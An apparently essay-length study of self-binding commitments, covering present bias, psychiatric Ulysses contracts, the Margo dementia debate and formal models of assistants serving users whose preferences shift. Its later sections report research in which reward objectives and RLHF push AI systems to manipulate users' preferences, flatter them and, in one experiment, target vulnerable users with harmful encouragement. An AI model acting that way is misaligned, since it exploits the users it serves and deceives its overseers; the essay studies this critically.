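The burger example can explain this if Alice underestimates her present bias. Suppose she believes that on Friday she will multiply the future by 0.6, when in fact she will multiply it by 0.5. She expects to be tempted, since 4 − (0.6 × 6) = +0.4, and arranges a fine of 1 that she will have to pay the next day if she gives in. She thinks this will be enough:

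4 − (0.6 × 7) = −0.2

On the evening itself it isn't:

4 − (0.5 × 7) = +0.5

So she eats the burger and pays the fine. Seen from Thursday, this is worth 0.5 × (4 − 7) = −1.5, worse than the −1 she would have had without any rule. If she had known herself perfectly, she would have set the fine above 2. If she had been more overconfident, and expected to multiply the future by 0.7, she would have thought she could resist unaided and not set a fine. This kind of commitment harms the person who knows she has a problem but underestimates it.

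John's results fit this explanation. Among equally inconsistent people, those who seemed more aware of their inconsistency were less likely to take up the account, but those who did chose higher penalties and defaulted less. Bai and colleagues estimate that people in their trial gave future costs and benefits 0.365 times the weight of present ones on average, but expected to give them 0.795 times the weight. The gap is large, though the estimates depend on the model.

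Making the commitment a little stronger may not help. When Bai and colleagues simulated contracts with slightly larger advance payments, people did even worse, presumably because many still failed to go and lost more money. Similarly, an assistant that reminds Alice of her rule but gives in after one more message could annoy her without stopping her from eating the burger.

Some arrangements that are easy to escape do seem to work. Ashraf and colleagues describe a plan by Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi in which American workers agreed in advance to put part of their future pay rises into a pension. Workers could withdraw by filling in a form, but most stayed in, and those who joined went from saving 3.5% of their income to 13.6% over 40 months. Because the workers chose whether to join, some of the increase may reflect the kind of people who did. It also helped that workers who did nothing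 kept saving, whereas the Indian patients had to go to a clinic. Alice's rule is somewhere in between, because she keeps to it by doing nothing but has to refrain from asking for a burger.

Emens (2025), in *Bound*, discusses contracts that people sign with themselves and nobody enforces. One, from Oprah Winfrey's magazine, commits the signer to twelve weeks without smoking and states that it carries no penalties apart from the effects on her health and self-respect. Emens suggests that such contracts show the signer is serious, give her a record to look back on, and help her imagine carrying out her plan. She also draws on research suggesting that people are more likely to do something after predicting that they will. If so, writing the rule may have helped Alice even if the assistant never enforces it.

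In the trials, people dealt with banks and clinics that followed fixed terms. They could not open the bank's locked collection box by arguing, although Ashraf and colleagues note that it was easy to break. Alice can argue with an assistant, so these results are only a rough guide to how well it would hold her to an earlier commitment.

### Whether the earlier self is any wiser

The calculations so far have treated Thursday's point of view as correct and Friday's as the mistake. Schelling doubted that this was fair. As a boy he saw a film about Admiral Byrd's Antarctic expedition and learned that the young Byrd had toughened himself by going outdoors in his shirtsleeves. Schelling decided to do the same by sleeping with one blanket too few. He made this decision at bedtime, when he was warm. In the night he woke too cold to fetch the blanket and swore to put it back the next day, but at the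 next bedtime he was warm again and always made the same choice. The warm boy could bind the cold one because he happened to be the one awake at bedtime, and it is hard to see why his judgment was wiser.

One argument for siding with the earlier self is that she is more impartial. Someone who cared equally about every day would value the burger at 4 − 6 = −2. Thursday's Alice agrees that it isn't worth having, because she halves both the pleasure and the cost. Friday's Alice disagrees only because the pleasure is immediate. Nagel thought prudence required this kind of neutrality between times.

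The reply is reasonable, but it assumes that the 4 and the 6 are correct. If the burger's harm to Alice is really only 3, an impartial judge would tell her to eat it, but after an alarming appointment she may rule it out because she thinks the harm is 6. She may also underrate the pleasure because she isn't hungry. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites research showing that hunger changes what people find desirable, and that people often form their preferences when someone asks about them. Asking Alice on a settings page "which foods should I help you avoid?" might therefore lead her to make a rule she would never have thought of otherwise, even if she is calm when she answers.

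Elster himself came to doubt his comparison of a country's constitution to Ulysses's ropes, as a way for a society to bind itself. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he recalls the historian Jens Arup Seip telling him that in politics people never try to bind themselves, only others, a view he had come to think was closer to the truth than his own. Elster also pointed out that people often write constitutions in a crisis, when passions are high, so the framers may be no calmer than the citizens they restrain.

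People can also bind themselves to guard against someone else. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines* reports that married women with little bargaining power at home spent 1,457 pesos more on goods such as sewing machines and kitchen appliances when they were offered a restricted account in their own name. For some of them, the restriction may have protected the money from their husbands rather than from their own temptations. That is a good reason to want the restriction, and a reason for a bank to be careful about releasing the money on request, since the husband may have prompted the request. Someone else may also have prompted the original rule, as when a partner nags Alice into giving up burgers.

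The best evidence for siding with people's earlier commitments comes from the smokers. Six months after the contract ended, those who had been offered it were still a little more likely to have quit, so some of them apparently still went along with their earlier wish to quit. This was true of only about one in twenty or thirty of the people offered the contract.

The earlier self's advantage is that she gives no special weight to tonight. But she is a poor judge of how weak she will be, as the failed contracts show, and she can't know which evenings will be special. This supports rules that expire or allow some exceptions more than it supports giving her complete control. A mistake in either direction does little harm when the choice is about burgers, but it can do serious harm when someone who is ill refuses the treatment she asked for while she was well.

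## Ulysses contracts in medicine

*Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* (Gergel and Owen, 2015) describes P, a former electrician with bipolar disorder who has been in hospital about twenty times. Most of his episodes are manic and last a few months. Mania brings relentless energy and confidence, and manic people often don't realize they are ill. In one episode, P lost his car and everything in his flat, including the bed.

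When P is well, he asks his doctors to detain and treat him as soon as the next episode begins, even if he still seems to have some control. He hates compulsory treatment, but he thinks it has always come too late. Once an episode begins, he resists treatment and seems to be coping, so he usually doesn't meet the threshold for detention until things are much worse.

P wants a Ulysses contract, an arrangement in which a person asks others in advance to override what the person later says. The psychiatric form is a self-binding directive, in which someone who is well asks to be treated when ill, even if they refuse at the time. The American clinical psychologist Kay Jamison, who has bipolar disorder and survived a suicide attempt, has written an agreement of this kind. It asks for hospital admission and electroconvulsive therapy if she reaches that state again, even if she then refuses.

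### How a self-binding directive works

Gergel and Owen propose the following procedure for someone like P:

1. While he is well, P writes the directive with a clinician who knows his history. Somebody checks that he understands what he is asking for and that nobody is pressuring him.
2. He lists the behavior that marks the start of an episode, and may specify how many signs must appear. P's own signs include fast speech, irritability, "bible-bashing", going traveling and talking about philosophical questions.
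3. When the signs appear, his clinical team offers him the treatment that the directive names.
4. If he refuses, the team immediately assesses whether he has the capacity to decide about treatment, using the directive as evidence.
5. If he lacks capacity, they detain and treat him as the directive recommends, unless new clinical information counts against it. A court or tribunal oversees this.
6. He can change or revoke the directive whenever he has capacity, and only then.

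In medicine and law, decision-making capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision. The decision doesn't have to be wise. A manic patient may reason fluently and still lack capacity, because mania tends to damage people's awareness that they are ill and their ability to apply information to themselves. Such a patient might be able to explain what mania does to people while being certain that he doesn't have it. Gergel and Owen cite a study in which 97% of people admitted to a psychiatric ward with mania had impaired capacity to decide about treatment. Patients often regain capacity in about a month.

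An ordinary advance directive would not do what P wants. In England, a legally binding one can only refuse treatment. P could also write a statement of his wishes, but it would not authorize anyone to treat him against his will. Ordinary directives apply only after somebody has judged that the patient lacks capacity, whereas P's would prompt and inform that judgment. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a study of German patients, relatives and professionals, adds that a patient can write and sign a standard psychiatric directive alone, but a self-binding one also needs the treatment team's signature. The patient can't revoke a self-binding directive in the circumstances for which it was written.

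Doctors can prevent more damage by stepping in earlier, but P is then more likely to still have capacity. The 97% figure doesn't resolve this, because it comes from people who were already ill enough to be on a ward. Gergel and Owen use the directive as evidence, which lets P help decide, while he is well, what will count as a loss of capacity in his case. This seems fair, because he has been through the same sequence so many times.

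A Ulysses contract is riskier when the signs that trigger it overlap with ordinary life. Gergel and Owen describe a Dutch directive, written under an earlier law, that authorized six weeks of detention and treatment for a woman with bipolar disorder if she showed at least two of eight signs. These included unusual spending, inviting people to dinner and buying presents. In principle, she could have been detained for planning a birthday party, because nobody had to assess her capacity first.

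Some writers would enforce a directive even against a patient who still has capacity, and one of them, Gallagher, treats this as the defining feature of a Ulysses clause. Gergel and Owen reject such enforcement because they think anyone with capacity must be free to revoke a directive. Their version is easier to defend, but it binds the patient only when the patient lacks capacity.

### What people with bipolar disorder think

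*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of people on the mailing list of Bipolar UK, a British charity. Of the 932 respondents with bipolar disorder, 77% thought a "self-binding statement" was definitely or probably a good idea, 13% were neutral and 10% were against it. The researchers also asked why, and 565 people gave answers clear enough to analyze. Of these, 463 (82%) were in favor, 37 were ambivalent and 65 were opposed.

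Of the 463 supporters, 411 (89%) said their thinking becomes distorted when they are unwell. Many described a definite shift, after which they could no longer make decisions properly. Only 13% mentioned practical benefits, such as quicker treatment or a lower risk of suicide, and 8% mentioned other benefits, such as greater autonomy. One person who already had such an arrangement with mental health staff wrote, "It gives back the power to me."

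About half of the opponents had practical objections. They worried that a directive would go out of date or would not fit the crisis when it came. One had a controlling family and feared what might happen if the plan were permanent. Some trusted doctors to respond to the symptoms in front of them and didn't want an earlier guess to get in the way.

Others objected to the idea itself. Four in ten opponents said their thinking when unwell could still be valid, and the same share thought a directive would violate their rights or show them too little respect. One wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human". Another enjoyed being manic, felt productive and made progress in life during those periods, and expected a psychiatrist to press for hospital treatment anyway. For this person, a directive that covered mania could be a form of lock-in, because they disagree with psychiatry about whether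 mania is bad at all.

In the group of 565, 36% of supporters had been detained at some point, compared with 25% of opponents, so the support is unlikely to come from people who don't know what compulsory treatment is like. But the sample was far from representative. The charity emailed 20,134 people, and only 5.6% completed the questionnaire or a parallel one for carers. Respondents were mostly white British, female and well educated, and they reported their own diagnoses. People already interested in planning ahead were probably more likely to reply.

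The question may also have encouraged agreement. It began "Some people think" and described the statement as a good idea. It asked whether an advance care plan should still apply even if the person no longer agreed with it during an episode, but did not mention detention or forced medication. Many written answers show that people had these in mind, but the 82% does not reliably measure support for them.

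A survey also can't be neutral in this dispute. People presumably answered it mostly when they were well, so it records what well people think about overruling themselves when ill. P's judgment when well deserves considerable weight, since he can remember both conditions and has lived with the results. But P would have answered differently when manic, and the survey can't show why that answer should count for less. Discounting it depends on the claim that he can't understand or weigh the decision when manic, which is why the assessment of capacity matters so much.

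In 2023, Lucy Stephenson and colleagues published a systematic review of the reasons given for and against self-binding directives in 50 articles. Both sides appealed to autonomy. Supporters said that directives let people control their own care, while critics said that they take control away when it matters. Critics also said that capacity is hard to assess, and questioned whether the person who writes a directive is the same person it later binds. The reviewers called for pilot projects. Nobody seems to have published a controlled comparison of whether people with such directives get treatment earlier, spend less time in hospital or come to less harm.

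### Dutch law in practice

The Netherlands introduced legal provisions for self-binding in 2008 and replaced them in 2020. Patients' organizations had asked for the original provisions because the general law let doctors intervene only when there was immediate danger. The current rules are in the law on compulsory mental health care, the *Wet verplichte geestelijke gezondheidszorg* (Officiële Bekendmakingen, 2018).

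Anyone aged 16 or over who can reasonably assess their own interests may write a directive with the clinician responsible for their care. It must state the circumstances that call for compulsory care, the care allowed and its maximum length, when the care must end, how long the directive is valid and which relatives to contact. An independent doctor or other approved expert must say whether the patient is capable of making the decision. The patient, the clinician and the institution's medical director all sign.

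The patient can withdraw the directive at any time, but must follow the same procedure as for writing it, including the expert's statement and the signatures. P could not cancel his directive by telling a nurse that he had changed his mind. The procedure distinguishes a considered withdrawal from a refusal during an episode, but it also makes withdrawal slow for a patient who is well.

Before anyone can treat a patient by force under a directive, the public prosecutor must apply to a judge for authorization, with a statement from an independent psychiatrist who has not treated the patient for at least a year. The patient gets a lawyer, and the judge hears the patient in person unless the patient is unable or unwilling to be heard. There is no ordinary appeal against the authorization, but the patient can later go to court over a decision about ending the care.

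*Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands* (Nauta and Meynen) explains that a judge can order compulsory care only if the patient has a mental disorder, the disorder creates a risk of harm, and the care is proportionate and a last resort. These criteria apply whether or not there is a directive, but with one the judge has to rule within three working days instead of three weeks. A directive may also help as evidence. Serious harm, in this law, includes a considerable risk of financial damage or social decline, and that risk may be easier to show if the patient has described the damage from earlier episodes.

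Some users think the directives do more than this. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham et al., 2023) reports interviews with seven patients who had directives, thirteen professionals and a policy expert. One patient said that doctors could now admit her even though she never became a danger to herself or others. A psychiatrist likewise said that a directive allowed treatment before the usual criterion of serious harm was met. These accounts are hard to reconcile with the text of the law, unless judges interpret the criterion more broadly when a directive exists.

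The interviewees mostly approved of the directives. They said writing one improved their relationships with doctors and made compulsory care less humiliating. Several also thought directives could reduce compulsion, because reminding patients of their own wishes sometimes persuaded them to accept treatment. This is encouraging for assistants that remind Alice of her rule, but the interviewees were giving their impressions, and van Melle and colleagues recruited people who had chosen to use the directives.

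They also described several ways in which a directive can fail:

- One woman had asked for medication immediately on admission, but her outpatient team didn't tell the ward about the directive for a week.
- Another woman's sister warned professionals that she was becoming ill. They replied that they had seen her the day before and nothing was wrong, but within weeks it was clear that the sister was right.
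- A nurse practitioner said that everyone, including the court, had agreed that a patient needed treatment at once, and the three-day authorization still didn't arrive in time.
- A man had asked for a particular drug during psychosis and didn't get it, probably because it is not a treatment for psychosis. He no longer expected psychiatrists to follow his instructions.

Few people in the Netherlands have written a directive, and doctors rarely provide compulsory care on the basis of one. The safeguards that make a directive acceptable also take time, and a manic episode can develop in a couple of days. Van Melle and colleagues suggest letting the patient's psychiatrist and a trusted person apply jointly, with a judge deciding within 24 hours. Nauta and Meynen report that the law as a whole has been called a "bureaucratic monster". According to the Hoge Raad, the Dutch supreme court, ministers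 sought advice in May 2025 on a draft amendment intended to make the law more workable.

### England and Wales, and the United Nations

In England and Wales, the *Mental Health Act 2025* creates a weaker arrangement called an advance choice document, a written statement of a person's decisions, wishes or feelings about psychiatric admission and treatment, made while the person has capacity, for use if they lose it. Under the part of the Act titled *Help and information for patients*, health bodies must arrange for people to get information about these documents and, where appropriate, help writing one. The Royal College of Psychiatrists points out in *Mental Health Bill (England and Wales) receives Royal Assent* (2026) that this falls short of a parliamentary committee's recommendation, which was a statutory right to make such a document.

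Clinicians will have to consider a patient's past and present wishes. NHS Providers, which represents health service trusts, says clinicians will need to give a reason for not following an advance choice document. The Act gives more protection to a valid advance refusal of medication. To override one, clinicians will generally need a compelling reason, such as having no suitable alternative, and a second doctor's certification.

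None of this would bind P. He could use the document to ask for early detention, and his doctors would have to consider the request, but they could detain him only on the usual grounds. The Act also tightens these grounds by requiring a risk of serious harm if the patient goes untreated. P wants detention before his condition looks that serious, so a reform meant to protect patients from unnecessary detention could make his request harder to grant. These provisions did not take effect when the Act became law in December 2025. In *The Mental Health Act 2025*, the law firm Hempsons expected most of the changes to take about two years and noted a suggestion that full implementation could take ten.

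The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities objects to the whole approach. In its 2014 General Comment No. 1, it rejected assessments of mental capacity as a basis for denying people legal capacity, the right to have their decisions recognized in law. As Gergel, Das and colleagues recount, the committee regards mental capacity as a "highly controversial" concept that depends on social and political context, and wants governments to abolish involuntary treatment. The respondent who valued being manic illustrates the concern, because a psychiatrist could easily mistake an unusual view of mania for an inability to think about it.

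But the committee supports advance planning, and says that the person who writes a directive should decide when it takes effect. P could therefore write his directive and choose the signs that trigger it, but nobody could use it to treat him while he objected. Gergel, Das and colleagues argue that such a directive can be an exercise of legal capacity, because the patient asked for the treatment. Their argument is persuasive for someone in P's position, though it doesn't answer the committee's worry about who decides that his objection no longer counts.

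### The case of Margo

P recovers from each episode and can revise his directive, but most people with advanced dementia never regain the abilities they would need to revise theirs. Philosophers have argued about this problem using the case of Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student, Andrew Firlik, described in 1991. She spent her days turning the pages of mystery novels in no particular order, listening to music and painting nearly the same picture again and again. Firlik thought she was one of the happiest people he had ever known.

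In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asks us to suppose that Margo, before her illness, had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening disease if she developed Alzheimer's. Now she has pneumonia, say, and antibiotics would probably cure it. Dworkin's argument for following the document goes roughly like this:

1. People have experiential interests, in having enjoyable experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones, and critical interests, in living the kind of life they think is good.
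2. Critical interests concern a person's life as a whole, and she can still have them after losing the ability to think about them.
3. Autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives according to their own values. Margo can no longer do this, so her present wishes don't have the authority that her earlier decision had.
4. Respect for her autonomy and concern for her critical interests therefore both favor the document.

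The second premise is more plausible than it may sound. If a woman spends her life building up a charity and its director ruins it while she is in a coma, most people would say something has gone badly for her. Dworkin calls the authority of earlier competent decisions "precedent autonomy". Gergel and Owen mention his example of a Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood transfusions in advance and then, in a deranged state, begs for one. Dworkin thinks the doctors should follow the earlier refusal. But he accepts that there might be other reasons to treat Margo, and that letting such a contented person die could seem unforgivable.

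Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, replied in 1995 that doctors should give Margo the antibiotics. She argues that many people take each day as it comes rather than planning their lives as a whole, so a policy built around critical interests favors one way of living. People who write directives may also know little about dementia. The healthy Margo might have imagined constant fear and humiliation, and she had no way to learn that her days would be pleasant. Dresser also takes seriously the possibility, from Parfit's Russian example, that a person can change so much that the earlier self has only a weak claim to decide for the later one.

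Dresser's point about information is the strongest of these, but its force depends on why Margo wrote the document. If she refused treatment because she expected to suffer, she was wrong about her future, and her reason for refusing no longer applies. If she knew that she might be happy and still didn't want her life to end that way, she made no such mistake, and her earlier wishes still conflict with her present interests. Even then, Dresser would say that the patient who would die is the one enjoying the music, and that she no longer cares about the interests she would be dying for.

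Agnieszka Jaworska took a position between them in 1999. She accepts that values matter more than passing desires, but denies that people need a view of their whole life to have values. On her account, people value something if they think it would be a mistake to stop wanting it, or if their sense of their own worth depends on it. Many people in the earlier and middle stages of Alzheimer's can still value things in this way. One of her examples, Dr. B, dismissed the games at his day center as "filler" but cared about taking part in a psychologist's research, which he thought was important work.

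Jaworska thinks carers should help people like Dr. B act on their present values, even if these patients can't work out how to do so on their own. This undermines Dworkin's third premise for a large group of patients. It doesn't settle Margo's case, because Firlik's description doesn't establish whether she still valued things or only enjoyed them. If she had lost the capacity to value, Jaworska's argument would be compatible with Dworkin's conclusion.

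### What carries over to assistants

None of these three arguments supports refusing Alice her burger. Dworkin gives priority to an earlier decision only when the person can no longer make such decisions, and Dresser and Jaworska give the present person more authority than he does. Gergel and Owen would let anyone with capacity revoke a directive. Alice is hungry and perhaps tired, but she still has capacity, because she knows what she is ordering, knows what her doctor said about her cholesterol, and can explain why she wants the burger anyway. An assistant that followed Gergel and Owen's standard for psychiatry would therefore order it.

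The closest medical comparison to Alice's rule is a contract for addiction, which resembles it much more than P's directive does. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* describes proposals under which doctors would hold a patient to an earlier agreement when she wants to give in to a craving, even though she is most likely still legally competent. This kind of contract is also the hardest to justify in medicine.

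Alice's rule has a good defense. Medicine sets a high standard because compulsory treatment can mean locking someone up and injecting her with drugs, whereas an assistant that declines to order a burger leaves Alice free to phone the restaurant. A doctor doesn't need a judge's permission to refuse a request for sleeping pills, and an assistant may not need a finding of incapacity to refuse a request that its user told it to refuse. This defense is weaker if the assistant also controls Alice's payments or can block other apps. The harder it is for her to get around a refusal, the more the refusal resembles compulsion and the more justification it needs.

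Medicine also divides the work among several people. Under Dutch law, one clinician helps to write a directive, another, a psychiatrist, examines the patient, a judge authorizes treatment, and a lawyer argues the patient's side. Alice's assistant would record her rule, decide whether it applies and enforce it, all in the few seconds after she sends a message. It can't examine her, and its only information about her evening may be what she types. The company behind it may also gain or lose money depending on what the assistant decides.

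An assistant is in a harder position if its user is P. While well, he might tell it to block any purchase over £200 when he starts sending messages at four in the morning. The possible harm is serious and he knows the pattern from long experience, so the reasons for holding him to the rule are much stronger than in Alice's case. But he might also be awake at four because his daughter is stranded abroad and needs a plane ticket. A clinician could talk to him and his family before deciding, which is a reason for the assistant to involve someone P has named rather than judge his capacity itself.

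Some of the practical lessons carry over more easily. The woman whose ward didn't hear about her directive for a week had the same problem as a user whose assistant fails to retrieve an instruction at the right moment. Specific signs are easier to apply than general ones, and directives need an end date and regular review. P and Alice can also look back on what happened and rewrite their instructions, which Margo could not do. After breakfast the next day, when hunger is unlikely to sway her, Alice can keep the rule if she is glad the assistant refused her or drop it if she is annoyed.

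Otto, whose notebook may be part of his mind, also has Alzheimer's disease. At first the notebook helps him do what he wants, such as visiting a museum. But he might write "Never let me move into a care home" in it and years later be happy in one. The entry may still be in his handwriting and within easy reach. His carers would have to decide whether it expresses what Otto values now or only what he used to value, and they could not settle this by reading it more carefully.

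## Formal models of serving a user whose preferences change

Otto's carers can decide whose wishes to follow when the problem comes up. Developers who train an assistant have to decide earlier, because training raises a score that has to reflect some version of the user.

The standard mathematical model of this kind of training is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a reward function that assigns a number to every step. The system learns a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected total reward. Usually one fixed reward function represents what the user wants, which fits poorly when preferences change, for example if Alice wants salads in March and burgers in June.

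### A model in which the user can change

Carroll and colleagues extend this to a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, which has five parts, ⟨S, Θ, A, T, Rθ⟩:

- S is the set of states of the outside world, such as whether dinner has arrived.
- Θ is the set of mental states the user could be in, and θ (theta) stands for any one of them.
- A is the set of actions open to the assistant.
- T gives the probability of the next world state and the next mental state, given the current ones and the assistant's action.
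- Rθ is the score that a user in mental state θ gives to a step.

Because T covers both kinds of state, an action can change the user as well as the world. For example, reassuring Alice about her cholesterol changes her mental state, while ordering a burger changes what is on the table. Mental states include moods and beliefs as well as preferences, because current methods of learning what people want can't separate them well.

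A user in one mental state can also score what happens while she is in another. When Alice is resolved, she has views about what she should eat when she has a craving, and vice versa. Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every reward function the user could come to have. Formally, this means that no single policy maximizes the expected sum of R(θ, t) over all steps for every θ in Θ, where R(θ, t) is the score that the user in state θ gives to step t.

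The main example is a user named Bob, whose assistant can either do nothing or show him conspiracy theories. Showing him the theories makes him a believer or keeps him one, and doing nothing returns him to his ordinary self.

| Who is scoring | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob | +10 | −100 |
| Believing Bob | −100 | +100 |

Ordinary Bob wants the assistant never to show him this material, even if he has become a believer. Believing Bob wants the assistant always to show it, so no policy is best for both. A designer could include Bob's mental state in the description of the world and use a single reward function, but would still have to choose which Bob's scores to use in it.

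### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of making that choice:

| Objective | What the system maximizes | What it does to ordinary Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Sum of R(θ, t), with θ as the user is at each step | Converts him, given three steps or more |
| Final reward | Sum of R(θ, t), with θ as the user is at the end | Converts him |
| Initial reward | Sum of R(θ, t), with θ as the user is at the start | Leaves him alone |
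| Natural shifts reward | Sum of R(θ, t), averaged over the states the user would probably have been in without the system | Leaves him alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, using only policies that leave the user's changes as they would have been | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | The present user's score for the next step only | Leaves him alone |
| Privileged reward | Sum of R(θ, t), with one θ that the designer picks | Depends on which Bob the designer picks |
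| ParetoUD | No sum; every version of the user must do at least as well as with no system | Leaves him alone |

Real-time reward can favor changing the user's preferences, even though its appeal is that the person living through each moment gets to judge it. Converting Bob gives a reward of -100 once and 100 at every later step. The total is 0 over two steps, against 20 for doing nothing, and 100 over three steps, against 30. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases in which the user can change once and can't change back. If the average reward available after the change is higher than the best available without it, influence will always be worthwhile over a long enough horizon.

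Real-time reward can even favor an action that every version of the user opposes. In another of their examples, a person scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Once influenced, the same person scores being left alone at 25 and further influence at 20. Both versions prefer to be left alone. Yet over ten steps, leaving the person alone earns 50, while influencing them until the last step earns 0 + (8 × 20) + 25 = 185, because the influenced person gives higher scores.

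Final reward is even worse for Bob. Even with a single step, the system scores higher by converting him, because he rates the conversion after his preferences have changed and gives it 100.

The initial-reward objective protects Bob if he starts out as his ordinary self, but if he starts out as a believer, the system keeps him one. If he then drifts back to his ordinary self by chance, the system converts him again, against his wishes at the time, an effect known as lock-in. The objective can also make someone miserable for the sake of an old ambition, as with Derek, the reluctant poet, who would rate his new life at −10 per step.

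Natural shifts reward avoids lock-in by letting the user change as he would have without the assistant. But it rules out helping him change for the better, and it still pushes Derek into poetry, because he would have kept his ambition without the assistant. Constrained real-time reward is safer, but in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples the only policy it allows is to do nothing.

A myopic system has no incentive to change Bob for the sake of later reward. It may still change people as a side effect, since clickbait gets a click now but loses the user's trust later. It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. Suppose a video service picks each video by predicting how long the whole session will last, then retrains on the results. Carroll and colleagues show that, with good enough predictions, repeating this leads to the same behavior as planning the whole session in advance.

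Privileged reward works if the designer picks the right version of the user, but choosing that version was the original problem. Attempts to find a person's "real" preferences behind their biases are examples of this approach, as is coherent extrapolated volition.

ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose, first rules out any policy that some version of the user would score below doing nothing. It then chooses from the rest a policy that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. Taylor, for example, is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Every possible version of Taylor agrees that staying stuck is worst, so the assistant may encourage either career. The possible versions of a user rarely agree this much, and for Bob the assistant may do nothing.

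That looks like the right answer for Bob, but Carroll and colleagues retell the story with identical numbers for Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. She gives −100 to a nudge from her AI trainer and +10 to being left in peace. Once she is exercising, she gives nudges +100 and wants them even on days when she is tired. Many people would side with energetic Diana and with ordinary Bob, but no formula that uses only the numbers can do both. A better model might include the difference between exercise and conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues accept that their point relies partly on what the model omits, but they doubt that designers could collect everything relevant for every situation an assistant will meet.

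### What current training rewards

In 2024, Carroll and colleagues argued that developers were already choosing among these objectives without intending to. Recommender systems that learn by reinforcement from clicks resemble real-time reward, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people read and compare a language model's responses, and the model is trained to produce the kind they prefer. Because they judge each response after reading it, RLHF resembles final reward, and it can reward responses that flatter the reader or hide something. If each reply counts as one step, RLHF resembles the myopic objective.

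A developer could also learn a user's current preferences, then train the assistant on long simulated conversations scored by those preferences. This approach resembles optimizing initial reward. If Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot, currently approves of his unhealthy thought patterns, the chatbot would keep encouraging them after he might have begun to question them.

These comparisons make the strong assumptions that the system can infer the user's mental state from what it observes, that different people change in the same ways, and that training covers the situations that matter. Feedback also often comes from paid raters, which gives the system an incentive to win over the rater rather than Alice. Carroll and colleagues suspect that outcomes would be worse without these assumptions, because the learned reward would mix many people's mental states in no particular order.

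Experiments soon gave the general worry some support. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Some of these users described a temptation, such as drug use, and gave the model good ratings when it encouraged them. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to encourage them. When only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, it learned to recognize them from hints about their character, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

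Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harmful behavior, though it improved the model's results on safety tests. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Because the users were simulated and their descriptions hinted at who was gullible, we can't infer from the experiment how common the harmful behavior is in commercial products.

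Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, mathematically analyze a milder problem, sycophancy, in which a model affirms what a user believes even when the belief is false or unwise. Roughly, they show that training increases sycophancy when the responses the model might already give earn a higher average reward if they agree with the user than if they don't. Bias in the human ratings can create this gap. They also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from making sycophancy worse.

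Their result is narrower than Carroll and colleagues' argument, but it doesn't depend on anyone's preferences changing. If Alice says that a burger every night won't affect her cholesterol, an assistant trained with the penalty may be more likely to disagree, though whether it should then order the burger is a separate question.

### Alice over ten evenings

Alice's case is small enough to work through by hand. The numbers below are invented to show how the objectives differ.

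| Who is scoring | Healthy meal | Fast food |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved Alice | +2 | −3 |
| Craving Alice | −1 | +3 |

Alice is resolved for the first three evenings and craving for the other seven. The assistant chooses every dinner.

Under initial reward, resolved Alice scores all ten evenings. Ten healthy meals earn 10 × 2 = 20 and ten fast-food meals earn 10 × (−3) = −30, so the assistant serves ten healthy meals. Under final reward, craving Alice scores all ten evenings, including those before the craving began. Ten fast-food meals earn 10 × 3 = 30, so the assistant serves ten fast-food meals.

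Real-time reward gives each Alice the dinners she wants on her own evenings:

(3 × 2) + (7 × 3) = 27

By the same measure, ten healthy meals would earn (3 × 2) + (7 × −1) = −1, and ten fast-food meals (3 × −3) + (7 × 3) = 12. The compromise seems fair enough until the assistant can affect when Alice switches. Suppose it can soothe her health worries so that she starts craving after the first evening instead of the third:

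(1 × 2) + (9 × 3) = 29

The assistant gains two points by wearing down the resolution it was supposed to protect. The gain comes from evenings two and three, when Alice is craving and awards 3 points each evening if contented, whereas a resolved Alice would have awarded 2. It therefore depends on craving Alice and resolved Alice using the same scale. If craving Alice exaggerates and her scores should count for half, soothing her lowers the total from 16.5 to 15.5.

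Natural shifts reward removes the incentive to soothe Alice, because resolved Alice still scores evenings two and three whatever the assistant does to her. Constrained real-time reward forbids the soothing. A myopic assistant gains nothing from soothing her, because doing so raises its reward only on later evenings. But under all three objectives the assistant serves three healthy meals and seven of fast food, which is what Alice would have eaten with no assistant, and she gets no benefit from having made her rule.

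ParetoUD compares each plan with those same ten dinners. If the assistant serves h healthy meals, the two Alices score the whole plan like this:

- Resolved Alice: 2h − 3(10 − h) = 5h − 30
- Craving Alice: −h + 3(10 − h) = 30 − 4h

With no assistant, h is 3, and the scores are −15 and 18. Resolved Alice does at least that well only if h is 3 or more, and craving Alice does only if h is 3 or less. The assistant may therefore serve only plans with exactly three healthy meals. It can move them to different evenings, but it can't add one.

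Someone willing to compare the two Alices' scores could combine them using equal weights of the kind Pettigrew discusses. Replacing a burger with a salad raises resolved Alice's score by 5 and lowers craving Alice's by 4, so equal weights would favor ten healthy meals. But if craving Alice's scores were 1.5 times as large, the swap would lower her score by 6, and equal weights would favor ten burgers.

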